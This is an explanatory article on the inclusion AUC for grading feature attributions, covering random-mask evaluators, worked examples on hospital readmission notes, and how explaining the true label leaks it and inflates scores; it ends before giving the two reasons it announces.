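# Scoring explanations by the features they keep: the inclusion (incremental) AUC and how it can reward leakage

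## What is a feature attribution, and when is it faithful?

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part, or feature, of an input to a machine-learning model. A higher score marks a feature as more important to the output being explained. A feature may be a word in a document, a patch of an image or a laboratory value in a patient's record. People use attributions when a model is too complex to interpret directly, for instance to check whether a medical classifier relies on an artefact in its X-rays.

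Dozens of methods compute such scores, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order. Researchers therefore need a way to grade attributions. To compute one such grade, the inclusion AUC, they keep only the highest-scoring features, measure how well a separate model predicts the correct label from them, and average the result over subsets of every size.

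In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) applied this grade to a model that reads a hospital discharge note and predicts whether the patient will be readmitted within 30 days. They trained and tested it on 5,926 notes, half of them from patients who were readmitted. The model is a version of the language model BERT and reads each note in segments of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token is a feature, the classes are readmission and no readmission, and the true label is what actually happened to the patient.

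Suppose a method scores the four words in the phrase "pt denies chest pain" ("pt" is short for patient) from such a note as evidence for readmission. The scores, invented for this example, are 0.0, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and a negative score counts against readmission. Keeping the top 50% of the words leaves "chest pain" and removes "denies", which reversed its meaning. The kept subset, together with its values, is an explanation. The mask is the pattern of kept and hidden positions, here 0, 0, 1, 1.

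In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) write an explanation as this pair of mask and values, because a value means little without its position. For example, a heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal. An attribution yields one explanation for each percentage of features kept. In a full segment of 128 tokens, the top 10% is 13 tokens.

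### How four common methods produce scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the model's expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

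*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which makes many copies of one input with random features missing and runs the model on each. LIME then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the feature scores.

The other two methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the real input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the change in that feature's value between the two inputs. Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. It uses the gradient at an internal layer to weight that layer's channels, then adds the weighted channels into a coarse map of the regions that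 favour a class. Grad-CAM does not apply to the readmission model, which is not convolutional.

All four methods need a class as well as an input. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. An explanation of another diagnosis would need its own scores. With SHAP and a two-class model, the two probabilities add up to one, so switching the explained class from readmission to no readmission reverses the sign of every score, and the tokens that ranked first now rank last.

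Which class should the user pick if the model gives a patient a 60% chance of readmission, but the patient then stays well at home?

- Explaining the true label means asking for evidence of no readmission. This is possible only where the outcome is already on record, and it opens the way to label leakage, in which information about the outcome enters the explanation.
- Explaining the predicted class means asking for evidence of readmission, since that is the answer the model favours.
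- Explaining a fixed class means asking for evidence of readmission for this patient and for every other, whatever the model predicts and whatever happened.

Explaining a fixed class is useful when the question is about one outcome. For example, Jethani and colleagues describe a chemist who wants to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacterial growth. They leave open how best to evaluate such explanations.

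### Faithful or merely convincing

An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made that prediction.

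A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was a useful predictor in training. Someone grading the explanation by how plausible it looked would have marked it down and missed the defect in the model.

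*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those drawn by people. This comparison cannot establish faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is one reason to want scores that need no human annotation.

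They also don't accept better user performance as a substitute. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn which predictions to trust and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Annotation is also slow and expensive, and sometimes nobody can supply it. Jethani and colleagues point out that a neural network can predict diabetes from an electrocardiogram, but that practitioners do not yet know what in the signal indicates the disease.

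Unfortunately, faithfulness has no agreed formal definition to put in place of human judgement. Jacovi and Goldberg found none in 2020. They also argued against a simple yes or no: an explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and the useful question is how far one can rely on it for a given model and task. More recent work has not settled the matter. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three established tests:

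| Test | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The fall in the predicted class's probability when only the selected features remain | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness | The fall in that probability after deletion of the selected features | Higher |
| Infidelity | The squared gap between the change in output that the scores imply and the change that occurs when the input is perturbed | Lower |

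They prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For example, the first two might give conflicting results when a discharge note mentions heart failure twice. One mention may be enough to sustain the prediction, so an explanation consisting of that mention does well on sufficiency. It does badly on comprehensiveness because deleting it leaves the other mention in place, so the prediction changes little.

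Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an "incompletely specified" relation, and that anyone who tests for it must justify the details of the test by how the explanation will be used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and every test is a proxy.

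### What predicts the label, and what the model uses

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of explanation. A data explanation identifies the features that carry information about the label, while a model explanation identifies the features that a particular model uses. The two can differ when features are correlated.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey records of 25,535 people. The researchers deliberately left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, then computed Shapley values in two ways. The first method fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. It gave BMI a score of zero, which correctly describes the model. The second fills in values that are likely given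 the known ones. It gave BMI some of the credit because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use.

Neither answer is a mistake. Chen and colleagues argue that the model is what matters for a bank's loan applicants. When they reset up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in order of importance, the predicted risk of default fell much further if the first kind of Shapley value set the order. For biological discovery they prefer the second kind. In a simulation where 40 genes out of 1,000 determined the response to a drug, the second kind recovered more of the true genes, since a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. A method that has only the data and the predictions, not the model itself, can only give a data explanation, as with *ExplainerPFN* (2026).

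Puli and colleagues aim to find subsets of the input that predict the label, which means explaining the data rather than the model. The inclusion AUC also depends on the true label, because it compares that label with the predictions a separately trained evaluator makes from the chosen features. A high score is therefore mainly evidence about the data. It supports a claim about the original model only to the extent that the evaluator behaves like that model. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep true labels out of tests of faithfulness, arguing that a model's errors need explaining as much as its successes.

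### Missing features and the unit of the score

Scores that don't need annotation mostly work by hiding features and measuring how the prediction changes. Most models cannot accept an input with arbitrary missing values, as Lundberg and Lee note, so something has to replace each hidden feature.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identify 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, and find that they do so in many different ways. Some insert zeros or blur part of an image. Others average the prediction over many possible values of the removed features, train a separate model for each subset of features, or train one surrogate model to handle missing features. The two Shapley calculations for the mortality model differ only in how they remove features. Jethani and colleagues replaced each hidden word in the discharge notes with a special mask token, and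 used zeros for images and electrocardiograms. Any such baseline value can itself change the prediction, so a measured drop may be partly due to the baseline value as well as the loss of the feature.

There remains the question of how to measure performance on the features that are left. Jethani and colleagues use the log-likelihood: the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label, averaged over the data. Suppose that for three patients the evaluator gives the true outcome probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat, the score is

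(ln 0.8 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.3) / 3 = (−0.223 − 0.511 − 1.204) / 3 ≈ −0.646.

A perfect evaluator would score 0, and one that always answered 50% would score −0.693. This evaluator does only slightly better than the second, and the third patient accounts for most of its shortfall from 0. Log-likelihood penalizes confident errors heavily. If the evaluator had given the third patient's true outcome a probability of 0.01, that patient alone would have contributed −4.605 to the sum.

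In most of machine learning, "AUC" means the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readmission model scores 0.775 on this measure. The inclusion AUCs that Jethani and colleagues report for attribution methods on the same task are instead averages of log-likelihoods, for which −0.693 is a coin toss and 0 is perfect. They range from −0.635 to −0.614, with the predicted class used for methods that need one to explain.

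## How is the inclusion AUC computed, and what does it measure?

Each of the readmission scores, from −0.635 to −0.614, summarizes a curve. To draw one, Jethani and colleagues take a set of test cases (584 discharge notes) that played no part in training. They also need an evaluator, a separate model that can predict the label from any subset of the features. For one attribution method, the steps are:

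1. Score the features of every test case and rank them from highest to lowest.
2. Choose a percentage n and keep the top n% of features in each case, rounding up to a whole number.
3. Mask all the other features.
4. Give the result to the evaluator and record the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true label.
5. Average these logarithms over the test set. The average is the height of the inclusion curve at n.
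6. Repeat for larger values of n up to 100, then take the area under the curve.

With the invented scores for "pt denies chest pain", the evaluator receives only "pain" at n = 25, with mask tokens in the other three positions. The input also includes "chest" from n = 50, "pt" from n = 75 and "denies" at n = 100. The ranking uses signed scores, so a word that counts strongly against the explained class comes last, however much it affects the prediction.

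In the notes, each feature is a token. For their other data, Jethani and colleagues group measurements into larger features, dividing a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG) into 125 segments and a retinal photograph into 289 squares. The top 10% of features is then 13 segments or 29 squares.

The "i" in iAUC stands for inclusion, because the paper defines the score as the area under the inclusion curve. "Incremental" would also describe the procedure, since n rises in steps.

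### The formula and the area

In symbols, the score is

iAUC = E[ log q( y | m(x, topₙ(e(x, y))) ) ].

Here x is an input, y is its true label and e(x, y) is the list of feature scores. The function topₙ turns the scores into a mask that keeps the highest-scoring n% of features, m applies the mask, and q is the probability that the evaluator gives to y. E is an average over the test cases and over n, weighting all values of n from 0 to 100 equally. The label appears twice because a method that explains the true label also uses y to compute its scores.

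Jethani and colleagues measure the curve at 13 values of n, clustered at the two ends of the range: 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50, 75, 85, 90, 95, 99 and 100. They estimate the area with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average height of the curve.

Two invented curves with only four points show the calculation:

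| n | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 25 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| 50 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| 100 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The first two intervals each cover a quarter of the range and the last covers half. Each interval contributes its width times the average of its two end points:

A: 0.25 × (−0.545) + 0.25 × (−0.325) + 0.5 × (−0.225) = −0.33

B: 0.25 × (−0.645) + 0.25 × (−0.525) + 0.5 × (−0.325) = −0.455, or about −0.46

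Method A scores higher because its top-ranked features are more informative. Any two curves from the same evaluator and test set have the same end points. The evaluator receives no features at n = 0 and all of them at n = 100, regardless of the ranking.

Under the trapezoid rule, a point's weight in the AUC is half the distance between its neighbours. On the 13-point grid, n = 50 has 25% of the weight, and the points at 25, 50 and 75 together have 60%. The four points from 0 to 10 have 12.5%. This follows from giving every n equal importance, but it may not suit someone who plans to show a doctor the top 10% of a note. The height of the curve at n = 10 is more useful for that purpose. Jethani and colleagues recommend using the curve this way, to find out how much of the model's performance a given percentage of features recovers. They suggest trying another attribution method if that share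 is too low.

Inclusion AUCs are useful for comparing methods on one dataset with one evaluator, but not for comparing datasets, because the score an evaluator can get from label frequencies alone varies between datasets. On the balanced readmission data, that score is −0.693. An inclusion AUC of −0.614 on this task corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 54% for the true label, and −0.635 to about 53%, so the methods are close together. The reported scores are much higher on the ECG task, which is to detect a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, and run from −0.130 to −0.068. However, only 7.75% of the ECGs show the fault, so an evaluator that knew only this percentage would already score about −0.27.

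### Training an evaluator on random masks

If the original model is used as the evaluator, the mask tokens themselves can distort its predictions, because it was trained on complete inputs. One response is to retrain an evaluator on the masked inputs that each attribution method produces, but this takes a lot of compute and creates other problems. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed training a single evaluator, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs. Later papers call this evaluator a surrogate.

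To train it, they take a case from the training data and flip a fair coin for every feature. Heads keeps the feature and tails replaces it with a mask token. The evaluator predicts the true label from what remains, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make the label more probable. Over many cases and many masks, this maximizes

E[ log q( y | m(x, r) ) ],

where r is the random mask. *Don't be fooled* states the objective differently, as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. One is the distribution of the label given the full input, and the other is the evaluator's prediction from the masked input. The two objectives have the same solution. The KL divergence is the expected log-probability of the label under the first distribution minus its expected log-probability under the second, and only the second depends on the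 evaluator.

The optimal evaluator returns the true probability of the label given only the kept values. The proof in *Have We Learned to Explain?* is roughly as follows.

The coin flips don't depend on the patient, so the cases that receive a particular mask are a random sample of all cases. The training objective is then an average over separate prediction problems, one for each possible mask. The mask token lies outside the range of real feature values, so the evaluator can always tell which features are missing and apply a different rule to each mask. A sufficiently flexible evaluator can therefore solve each problem as well as possible without doing worse on the others.

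The average log-likelihood is highest when the evaluator predicts the true proportion, so that is what it should learn to predict. Suppose 100 notes look identical once masked, and 60 of them belong to patients who were readmitted. The evaluator has to give all 100 the same probability of readmission. Predicting 60% gives an average log-likelihood of −0.673, compared with −0.693 for 50% and −0.778 for an overconfident 80%.

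The masks used in training must be independent of the label. If the training procedure hid "denies" only in the notes of readmitted patients, the evaluator could learn to predict readmission from the gap. With random masks, a gap carries no information about the label. Whether random masking is enough to expose every explanation that encodes the label is a separate question.

### How close real evaluators come

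The mask token is one point where practice departs from the proof, because the zeros that mark missing features in ECGs and images are also possible values of a trace or a pixel. A whole segment of exact zeros is probably rare enough in a real trace for the evaluator to recognize it as missing, but the proof does not cover the ambiguous cases. Covert and colleagues point out that training with missing features at least lets a model learn to treat the replacement value as missing, which an ordinary model is not trained to do. *A dynamic risk score for early prediction of cardiogenic shock* (2023), a clinical study, solves the problem more cleanly by giving its surrogate model an indicator for each feature along with its value. Masking sets the value to zero and the indicator to −1, so the model can distinguish a measured zero from a missing value.

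A larger difficulty is that fair coins rarely produce sparse masks. Out of 128 tokens they keep 64 on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. A mask that keeps only the top 10%, or 13 tokens, is nine standard deviations below this average and will almost never occur in training. The proof requires only that every mask can occur, because it assumes that the evaluator reaches its optimum. A real evaluator has finite data and must extrapolate to masks this sparse, so its predictions may be least reliable for short explanations, which people are most likely to read. Drawing the number of kept features uniformly, then choosing which ones to keep, would cover all sizes better and still meet the proof's requirement.

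Two checks give some reassurance. In *Don't be fooled*, the evaluator performs almost as well as the original model, or slightly better, when both receive the full input:

| Task | Original model (ROC AUC) | Random-mask evaluator (ROC AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| ECG | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Retinal images | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Readmission | 0.775 | 0.774 |

This shows that training on random masks did little harm at n = 100. It does not test the evaluator on smaller subsets.

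*Have We Learned to Explain?* compares the single evaluator with a collection of separately trained models. It uses artificial datasets with 11 features, which have 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible subsets, and Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for every subset. They graded several explanation methods with both the single evaluator and the collection. The single evaluator gave slightly lower scores, but they report that the trend among methods stayed the same.

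That is broadly right, except on the first dataset, where the evaluator gave ROC AUCs of 0.742 to L2X and 0.740 to INVASE, two methods that learn to select features. The separate models gave them 0.759 and 0.767, reversing their order. On the second dataset, the evaluator's error for each method was only 0.005. With 10,000 training cases, each of the 2,048 masks comes up about five times in every pass through the data, so this is a much easier setting than a 128-token note. Small differences in inclusion AUC between methods on real text therefore deserve caution.

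### What a high score shows

If the evaluator is accurate, a high inclusion AUC means that just a few of the top-ranked values are enough to predict the label well. A hospital could use it to learn, for example, that a short extract from a note carries most of the predictive information.

The inclusion AUC is computed from the data, the attribution and the evaluator. The model being explained can affect it only through the attribution's feature scores, so a high AUC does not mean that the model relied on the values of the included features.

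Suppose the drug name "furosemide" appears in exactly those notes that mention heart failure, and the model uses the diagnosis but not the drug name. An attribution that ranks the drug first is wrong about the model, but it gets the same inclusion AUC as an otherwise identical one that ranks the diagnosis first, because either term gives the evaluator the same information. Someone could even compute an attribution from the training data alone, and its score would be the same whether the model was a trained BERT or an untrained copy.

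A low score does not prove that an attribution is unfaithful either. The newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" because the word predicted atheism in its training messages. An evaluator trained on the same messages would learn the same shortcut and give a good score to an attribution that ranked "Posting" first. On messages from another source, where the word did not predict atheism, the score could fall sharply even though the attribution still described the classifier correctly.

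### Earlier versions and the choice of target

The inclusion curve is older than the random-mask evaluator. *Don't be fooled* cites several papers, including one by Samek and colleagues (2017), for the general strategy of adding features in order of importance and measuring performance. It cites two papers for the curve itself: Arras and colleagues (2017), who studied sentiment analysis, and Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), whose insertion test tracks the probability of a class as features are added back. Samek and colleagues made predictions with a model trained on complete inputs, which doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

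The name "Inclusion AUC" appears in *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a neural network that estimates all of an input's Shapley values in one pass. The paper graded this network with a random-mask evaluator, which learns to reproduce the original model's output from masked images. Unlike the later score, this one measures accuracy, so 1 is perfect, and it takes the original model's predictions as the correct answers. The evaluator's top class counts as correct whenever it matches the class that the original model chose for the full image, even if that class is wrong.

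This changes what the evaluator estimates. With true labels, its ideal estimate for a set of kept words is the proportion of patients with those words in their notes who were readmitted. With the model's outputs, it is the model's average prediction over all notes that contain those words. If the model predicts 90% for half of these notes and 30% for the other half, the ideal estimate is 60%, regardless of how many patients were readmitted.

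Covert and colleagues make the same distinction among explanation methods. Measuring loss against the true label shows which features make a prediction more or less correct, while measuring it against the model's own output shows which features, by themselves, lead to a prediction similar to the one the model makes from the full input.

The two targets differ when the model is wrong, as with the earlier patient who had a 60% predicted chance of readmission but stayed well at home. An explanation for this patient scores well if it leads the evaluator to predict no readmission when the target is the true label, or readmission when the target is the model's predicted class. The predicted class is the better target for investigating why the model made the mistake, and using it meets Jacovi and Goldberg's demand to keep true labels out of tests of faithfulness.

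The inclusion AUC still does not show what the model relied on. The five-year mortality model did not use BMI, but BMI helps to predict that model's output. An evaluator trained on the model's outputs would learn to use BMI, so an attribution could score higher for ranking it highly. *FastSHAP* acknowledges that its own surrogate captures how the model depends on the information in each feature, not how the feature enters the model's calculation.

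The results in that paper also show that a method can score well even when its maps look unconvincing. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, KernelSHAP-S had the highest Inclusion AUC, 0.86, while the other seven methods scored between 0.71 and 0.79. Jethani and colleagues called this result "perhaps surprising" because the KernelSHAP-S maps were so noisy. One possible reason for the high score is that KernelSHAP-S computes its Shapley values from a surrogate trained in nearly the same way as the evaluator. That cannot be the whole explanation, since FastSHAP used the same kind of surrogate and scored only 0.78.

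### Why no single ranking is best at every n

Explanations that come from a ranking must be nested, so the top two features include the top one, the top three include the top two, and so on. The most predictive subsets of different sizes need not be nested in this way.

Jethani and colleagues illustrate the problem with three features. Together, x₁ and x₂ predict the label perfectly, but neither is much use alone. The third feature, x₃, predicts the label almost perfectly by itself. The best single feature is therefore x₃, but a ranking that puts x₃ first cannot have the best pair, x₁ and x₂, as its top two.

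For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips, and let the label be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Let x₃ be a copy of the label that is correct 95% of the time. Knowing only x₁ leaves each label equally likely, which gives a log-likelihood of −0.693. Knowing x₃ gives −0.199, and adding x₁ does not raise it. Knowing both x₁ and x₂ gives 0, the maximum.

| Ranking | One feature kept | Two kept | Three kept | Inclusion AUC |
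|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | −0.199 | −0.199 | 0 | −0.132 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | −0.693 | 0 | 0 | −0.231 |

With three features and rounding up, each size covers a third of the range of n, so the inclusion AUC is the average of the three values. The ranking that starts with x₃ scores higher, even though its top two features predict the label worse than x₁ and x₂ do. If x₃ were correct only 80% of the time, that ranking would score about −0.334 and the other would score higher.

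The ranking with the highest inclusion AUC is a compromise across feature-set sizes, and Jethani and colleagues warn against calling its top k features the "most predictive" k. The area is a sensible summary when nobody knows in advance how many features a user will look at. If the number is fixed, say at ten words per note, it is better to compare methods at that size and search for the best ten words directly than to take them from a ranking that must also work for five or fifty.

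## How can a few features predict the label better than the whole input?

In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues found inclusion curves that rise above their end point, n = 100, and then fall as the last features are added. Part of a discharge note seemed to predict readmission better than the whole note did. This is unexpected because extra information should not make a good predictor worse, so the curve should be highest at its end point.

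Those curves came from methods that explained the true label. Their choice of features can reveal that label to the evaluator, and this leakage inflates the inclusion AUC.

### Hiding the evidence against the label

In the invented scores for "pt denies chest pain", the top half for a readmitted patient is "chest pain". For a patient who stayed at home, SHAP would reverse the signs, and the top half would be "pt denies". Two patients with identical notes would get different extracts, each containing the words that favour that patient's actual outcome.

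Jethani and colleagues use the same phrase to illustrate the effect. Their hypothetical patient has a 55% chance of readmission according to the full discharge summary. Without the word "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

Suppose 100 patients have notes like this one, and 55 of them are readmitted. The effect on the score depends on whose notes lose the word:

| What the evaluator receives | True label's probability, 55 readmitted patients | True label's probability, 45 other patients | Average log-likelihood |
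|---|---|---|---|
| Full notes | 55% | 45% | −0.688 |
| "denies" hidden in every note | 80% | 20% | −0.847 |
| "denies" hidden only for readmitted patients | 80% | 45% | −0.482 |

Hiding the word in every note lowers the score because the evaluator becomes overconfident about the 45 patients who stayed at home. Hiding it only for readmitted patients raises the score, but that requires already knowing who was readmitted.

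The evaluator's predictions may all be accurate. Perhaps 80% of all patients whose notes contain the remaining words are readmitted. But in the last row of the table, every note that reaches the evaluator without "denies" belongs to a readmitted patient, so these notes are not a random sample of the notes containing those words.

Inputs with many weak clues leave more room for leakage. Suppose the two outcomes are equally common and a note contains ten independent clues, each pointing to the correct outcome 60% of the time. In one note, six clues point to readmission and four point to no readmission, so the chance of readmission is 69%. If a method keeps half of the clues to explain readmission, it will keep five that point to readmission, and the evaluator will predict an 88% chance of readmission. If it explains no readmission instead, it will keep the four clues that point to no readmission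 and one that points to readmission, and the evaluator will predict a 77% chance of *no* readmission.

These two probabilities are for opposite outcomes of the same note, yet they add up to 165%. An explanation of the true label makes that label look likely, whichever outcome occurred. Over many patients with this pattern of clues, the average log-likelihood would be −0.17 with the leaky explanations and −0.62 with the full notes.

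### A counterexample with two features

Jethani and colleagues use a case with two features to prove that leakage can occur even with a perfect evaluator. The first feature, x₁, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The second, x₂, is always ½. The label y is 1 with probability (x₁ + x₂)/2, which lies between ¼ and ¾, and 0 otherwise.

Their attribution method looks at both x₁ and y before it picks a feature to rank first:

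| x₁ | y | Feature ranked first | Probability of the true label from that feature | Probability of the true label from both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below ½ | 1 | x₂ | ½ | x₁/2 + ¼ (less than ½) |
| Above ½ | 1 | x₁ | x₁/2 + ¼ | The same |
| Below ½ | 0 | x₁ | ¾ − x₁/2 | The same |
| Above ½ | 0 | x₂ | ½ | ¾ − x₁/2 (less than ½) |

The method shows x₁ when x₁ points towards the true label. When x₁ points the wrong way, the method shows the constant, and the evaluator predicts 50%. The single feature never does worse than the full input, and it does better in two of the four rows.

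Take x₁ = 0.9, which gives y = 1 a probability of 70%. If y is 1, the evaluator says 70% either way. If y is 0, the full input gives the true label only 30%, but the method hides x₁ and the evaluator says 50%. The average log-likelihoods are

full input: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 = −0.611

one leaked feature: 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 = −0.458

To average over all values of x₁, write p for the probability that y = 1. It is spread evenly between ¼ and ¾, so its density is 2. The full input scores

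2 ∫ [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] dp, from ¼ to ¾, ≈ −0.650.

For the leaked feature, the cases with p below ½ mirror those above, so it is enough to count the upper half twice:

4 ∫ [p ln p + (1 − p) ln ½] dp, from ½ to ¾, ≈ −0.549.

With two features and rounding up, the evaluator sees one feature for n up to 50 and both from there on. The inclusion AUC is therefore the average of the two scores:

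| Method | One feature | Both features | Inclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by looking at y | −0.549 | −0.650 | −0.600 |
| Always ranks x₁ first | −0.650 | −0.650 | −0.650 |

The second method describes the data correctly, since all the information about y is in x₁ and a constant cannot predict anything. The leaky method gets the better score even though it ranks that constant first in 37.5% of cases.

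Training the evaluator on random masks does not prevent this, because the test masks come from the attribution method and here depend on the label.

### Why a method needs the label to beat the full input

A method that never sees the label cannot produce such a result on average. Jethani and colleagues prove this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it states that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Their proof runs as follows:

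1. If a method uses only the input x, the label can affect the explanation only through x. The chain is label → input → explanation.
2. By the inequality, the explanation contains no more information about the label than x does.
3. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label beforehand minus the uncertainty that remains. The starting uncertainty is the same for both, so at least as much remains after seeing the explanation as after seeing x.
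4. The remaining uncertainty, known as conditional entropy, is the best possible average log-likelihood with its sign reversed. The best predictor that sees only the explanation therefore scores no higher than the best predictor that sees x.
5. The evaluator may not be the best predictor from the explanation. Its shortfall is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so an imperfect evaluator can only lower the explanation's score further.

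A method that explains the true label breaks the first step, because the label also affects the explanation directly. Explaining a fixed class keeps the chain intact, because the choice of class contains no information about the individual patient. Explaining the predicted class also keeps it intact, because the model computes that class from x, but this introduces a different problem, overconfidence.

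To confirm that the label is responsible, we can give the rule in the counterexample a substitute label, drawn at random to equal 1 with the probability that x₁ implies. The rule still hides x₁ just as often, but it no longer uses the true label to pick the cases where hiding x₁ helps. The score for one feature falls from −0.549 to about −0.664, below the −0.650 of the full input.

The theorem is about averages. A method that can't see the label might hide "denies" from the note of a patient who is later readmitted, and the evaluator would then predict that patient's outcome better than it would from the full note. But hiding the word would worsen its predictions for similar patients who aren't readmitted, by at least as much on average.

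The theorem also does not guarantee that an explanation built from x alone is free of leakage, because the mask can still carry information about the label beyond what the kept values provide. Puli and colleagues call this encoding. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) call this second problem "label leakage" in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*. By their definition, a selector leaks if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of the label given the selected values. They prove that a selector leaks neither the label nor the hidden features only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values of the features it selects. The rule in the counterexample also fails this condition, because it uses y.

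### Curves above the full-input line

To see whether popular methods leak in practice, Jethani and colleagues drew inclusion curves for their three clinical datasets. They tested on 2,163 of the 21,430 ECGs in PTB-XL, 2,500 of the 88,702 retinal photographs in EyePACS, and discharge notes from the hospital database MIMIC-IV. The EyePACS photographs fall into five classes, from normal to the most severe form of diabetic retinopathy.

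The experiments covered seven class-dependent methods, whose scores change with the class they explain: SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, FastSHAP, SmoothGrad and SHAP-S. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and SHAP-S is a version of SHAP that uses a random-mask evaluator to handle missing features. Each method explained the true label. Grad-CAM could not run on the notes.

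On each graph, a horizontal line marks the evaluator's log-likelihood given the full input. On all three datasets, many of the methods produced curves that rose above this line.

Exceeding the full-input line does not by itself prove leakage. The theorem compares explanations with the best possible prediction from the full input, while the line shows what an imperfect evaluator achieved with finite data. If the evaluator predicts poorly from full inputs, the line will be too low, and even a method that does not leak can exceed it. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell leakage from an evaluator that predicts better with fewer features, unless one already knows how the features relate to the label.

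There are reasons to suspect such errors. If the training masks were drawn by fair coin flips, complete segments were even rarer than sparse ones, so the line would depend on a kind of input that was almost absent from the evaluator's training. The evaluator matched the original model on full inputs, but that check used ROC AUC, which depends only on the order of the predictions. An evaluator could rank patients perfectly and still give badly calibrated probabilities, which would lower its log-likelihood.

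A curve above the line is also weaker evidence of leakage on the retinal images, because the evaluator may have learned class proportions that don't match the test images. About 73.5% of the full dataset is normal and 2% is in the most severe class, but the test images are balanced across the five classes. If the evaluator learned the original proportions, it would predict "normal" too often. Using those proportions alone, it would score about −2.49 on the balanced images, while an even guess among five classes scores −1.61. Some of the published results fit this explanation. With the predicted class, five of the ten methods tested on the retinal images have inclusion AUCs below −1.61.

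### Separating leakage from evaluator error

The researchers addressed this ambiguity by adding two methods that don't use the label. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL are counterparts of SHAP-S and FastSHAP that favour features which keep the whole predicted distribution close to the full input's. By the theorem, neither can truly beat the full input on average. If their curves rise above the line, the excess must come from estimation error, and its size roughly indicates how large such errors are.

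The curves for SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL mostly stayed at or below the line, though FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the discharge notes. SHAP-S and FastSHAP, which explain the true label, exceeded it by more. Jethani and colleagues suggest that leakage, rather than evaluator error, is the main reason for the excess.

They repeated the comparison between SHAP-KL and SHAP-S on 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10. SHAP-S rose above the line and SHAP-KL did not. This is perhaps the cleanest of the comparisons, because SHAP-KL, which doesn't use the label, showed no excess that needed explaining.

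The comparison is good evidence that access to the label raises the scores. The methods in each pair compute Shapley values in similar ways, the same evaluator scores them, and the pattern appears in images, heart signals and text. A proof also shows that leakage is possible, and a simple mechanism would produce it.

It is weaker evidence about how much of the excess is leakage, because the argument assumes that evaluator error would help both kinds of method equally. There are two reasons to doubt this assumption.

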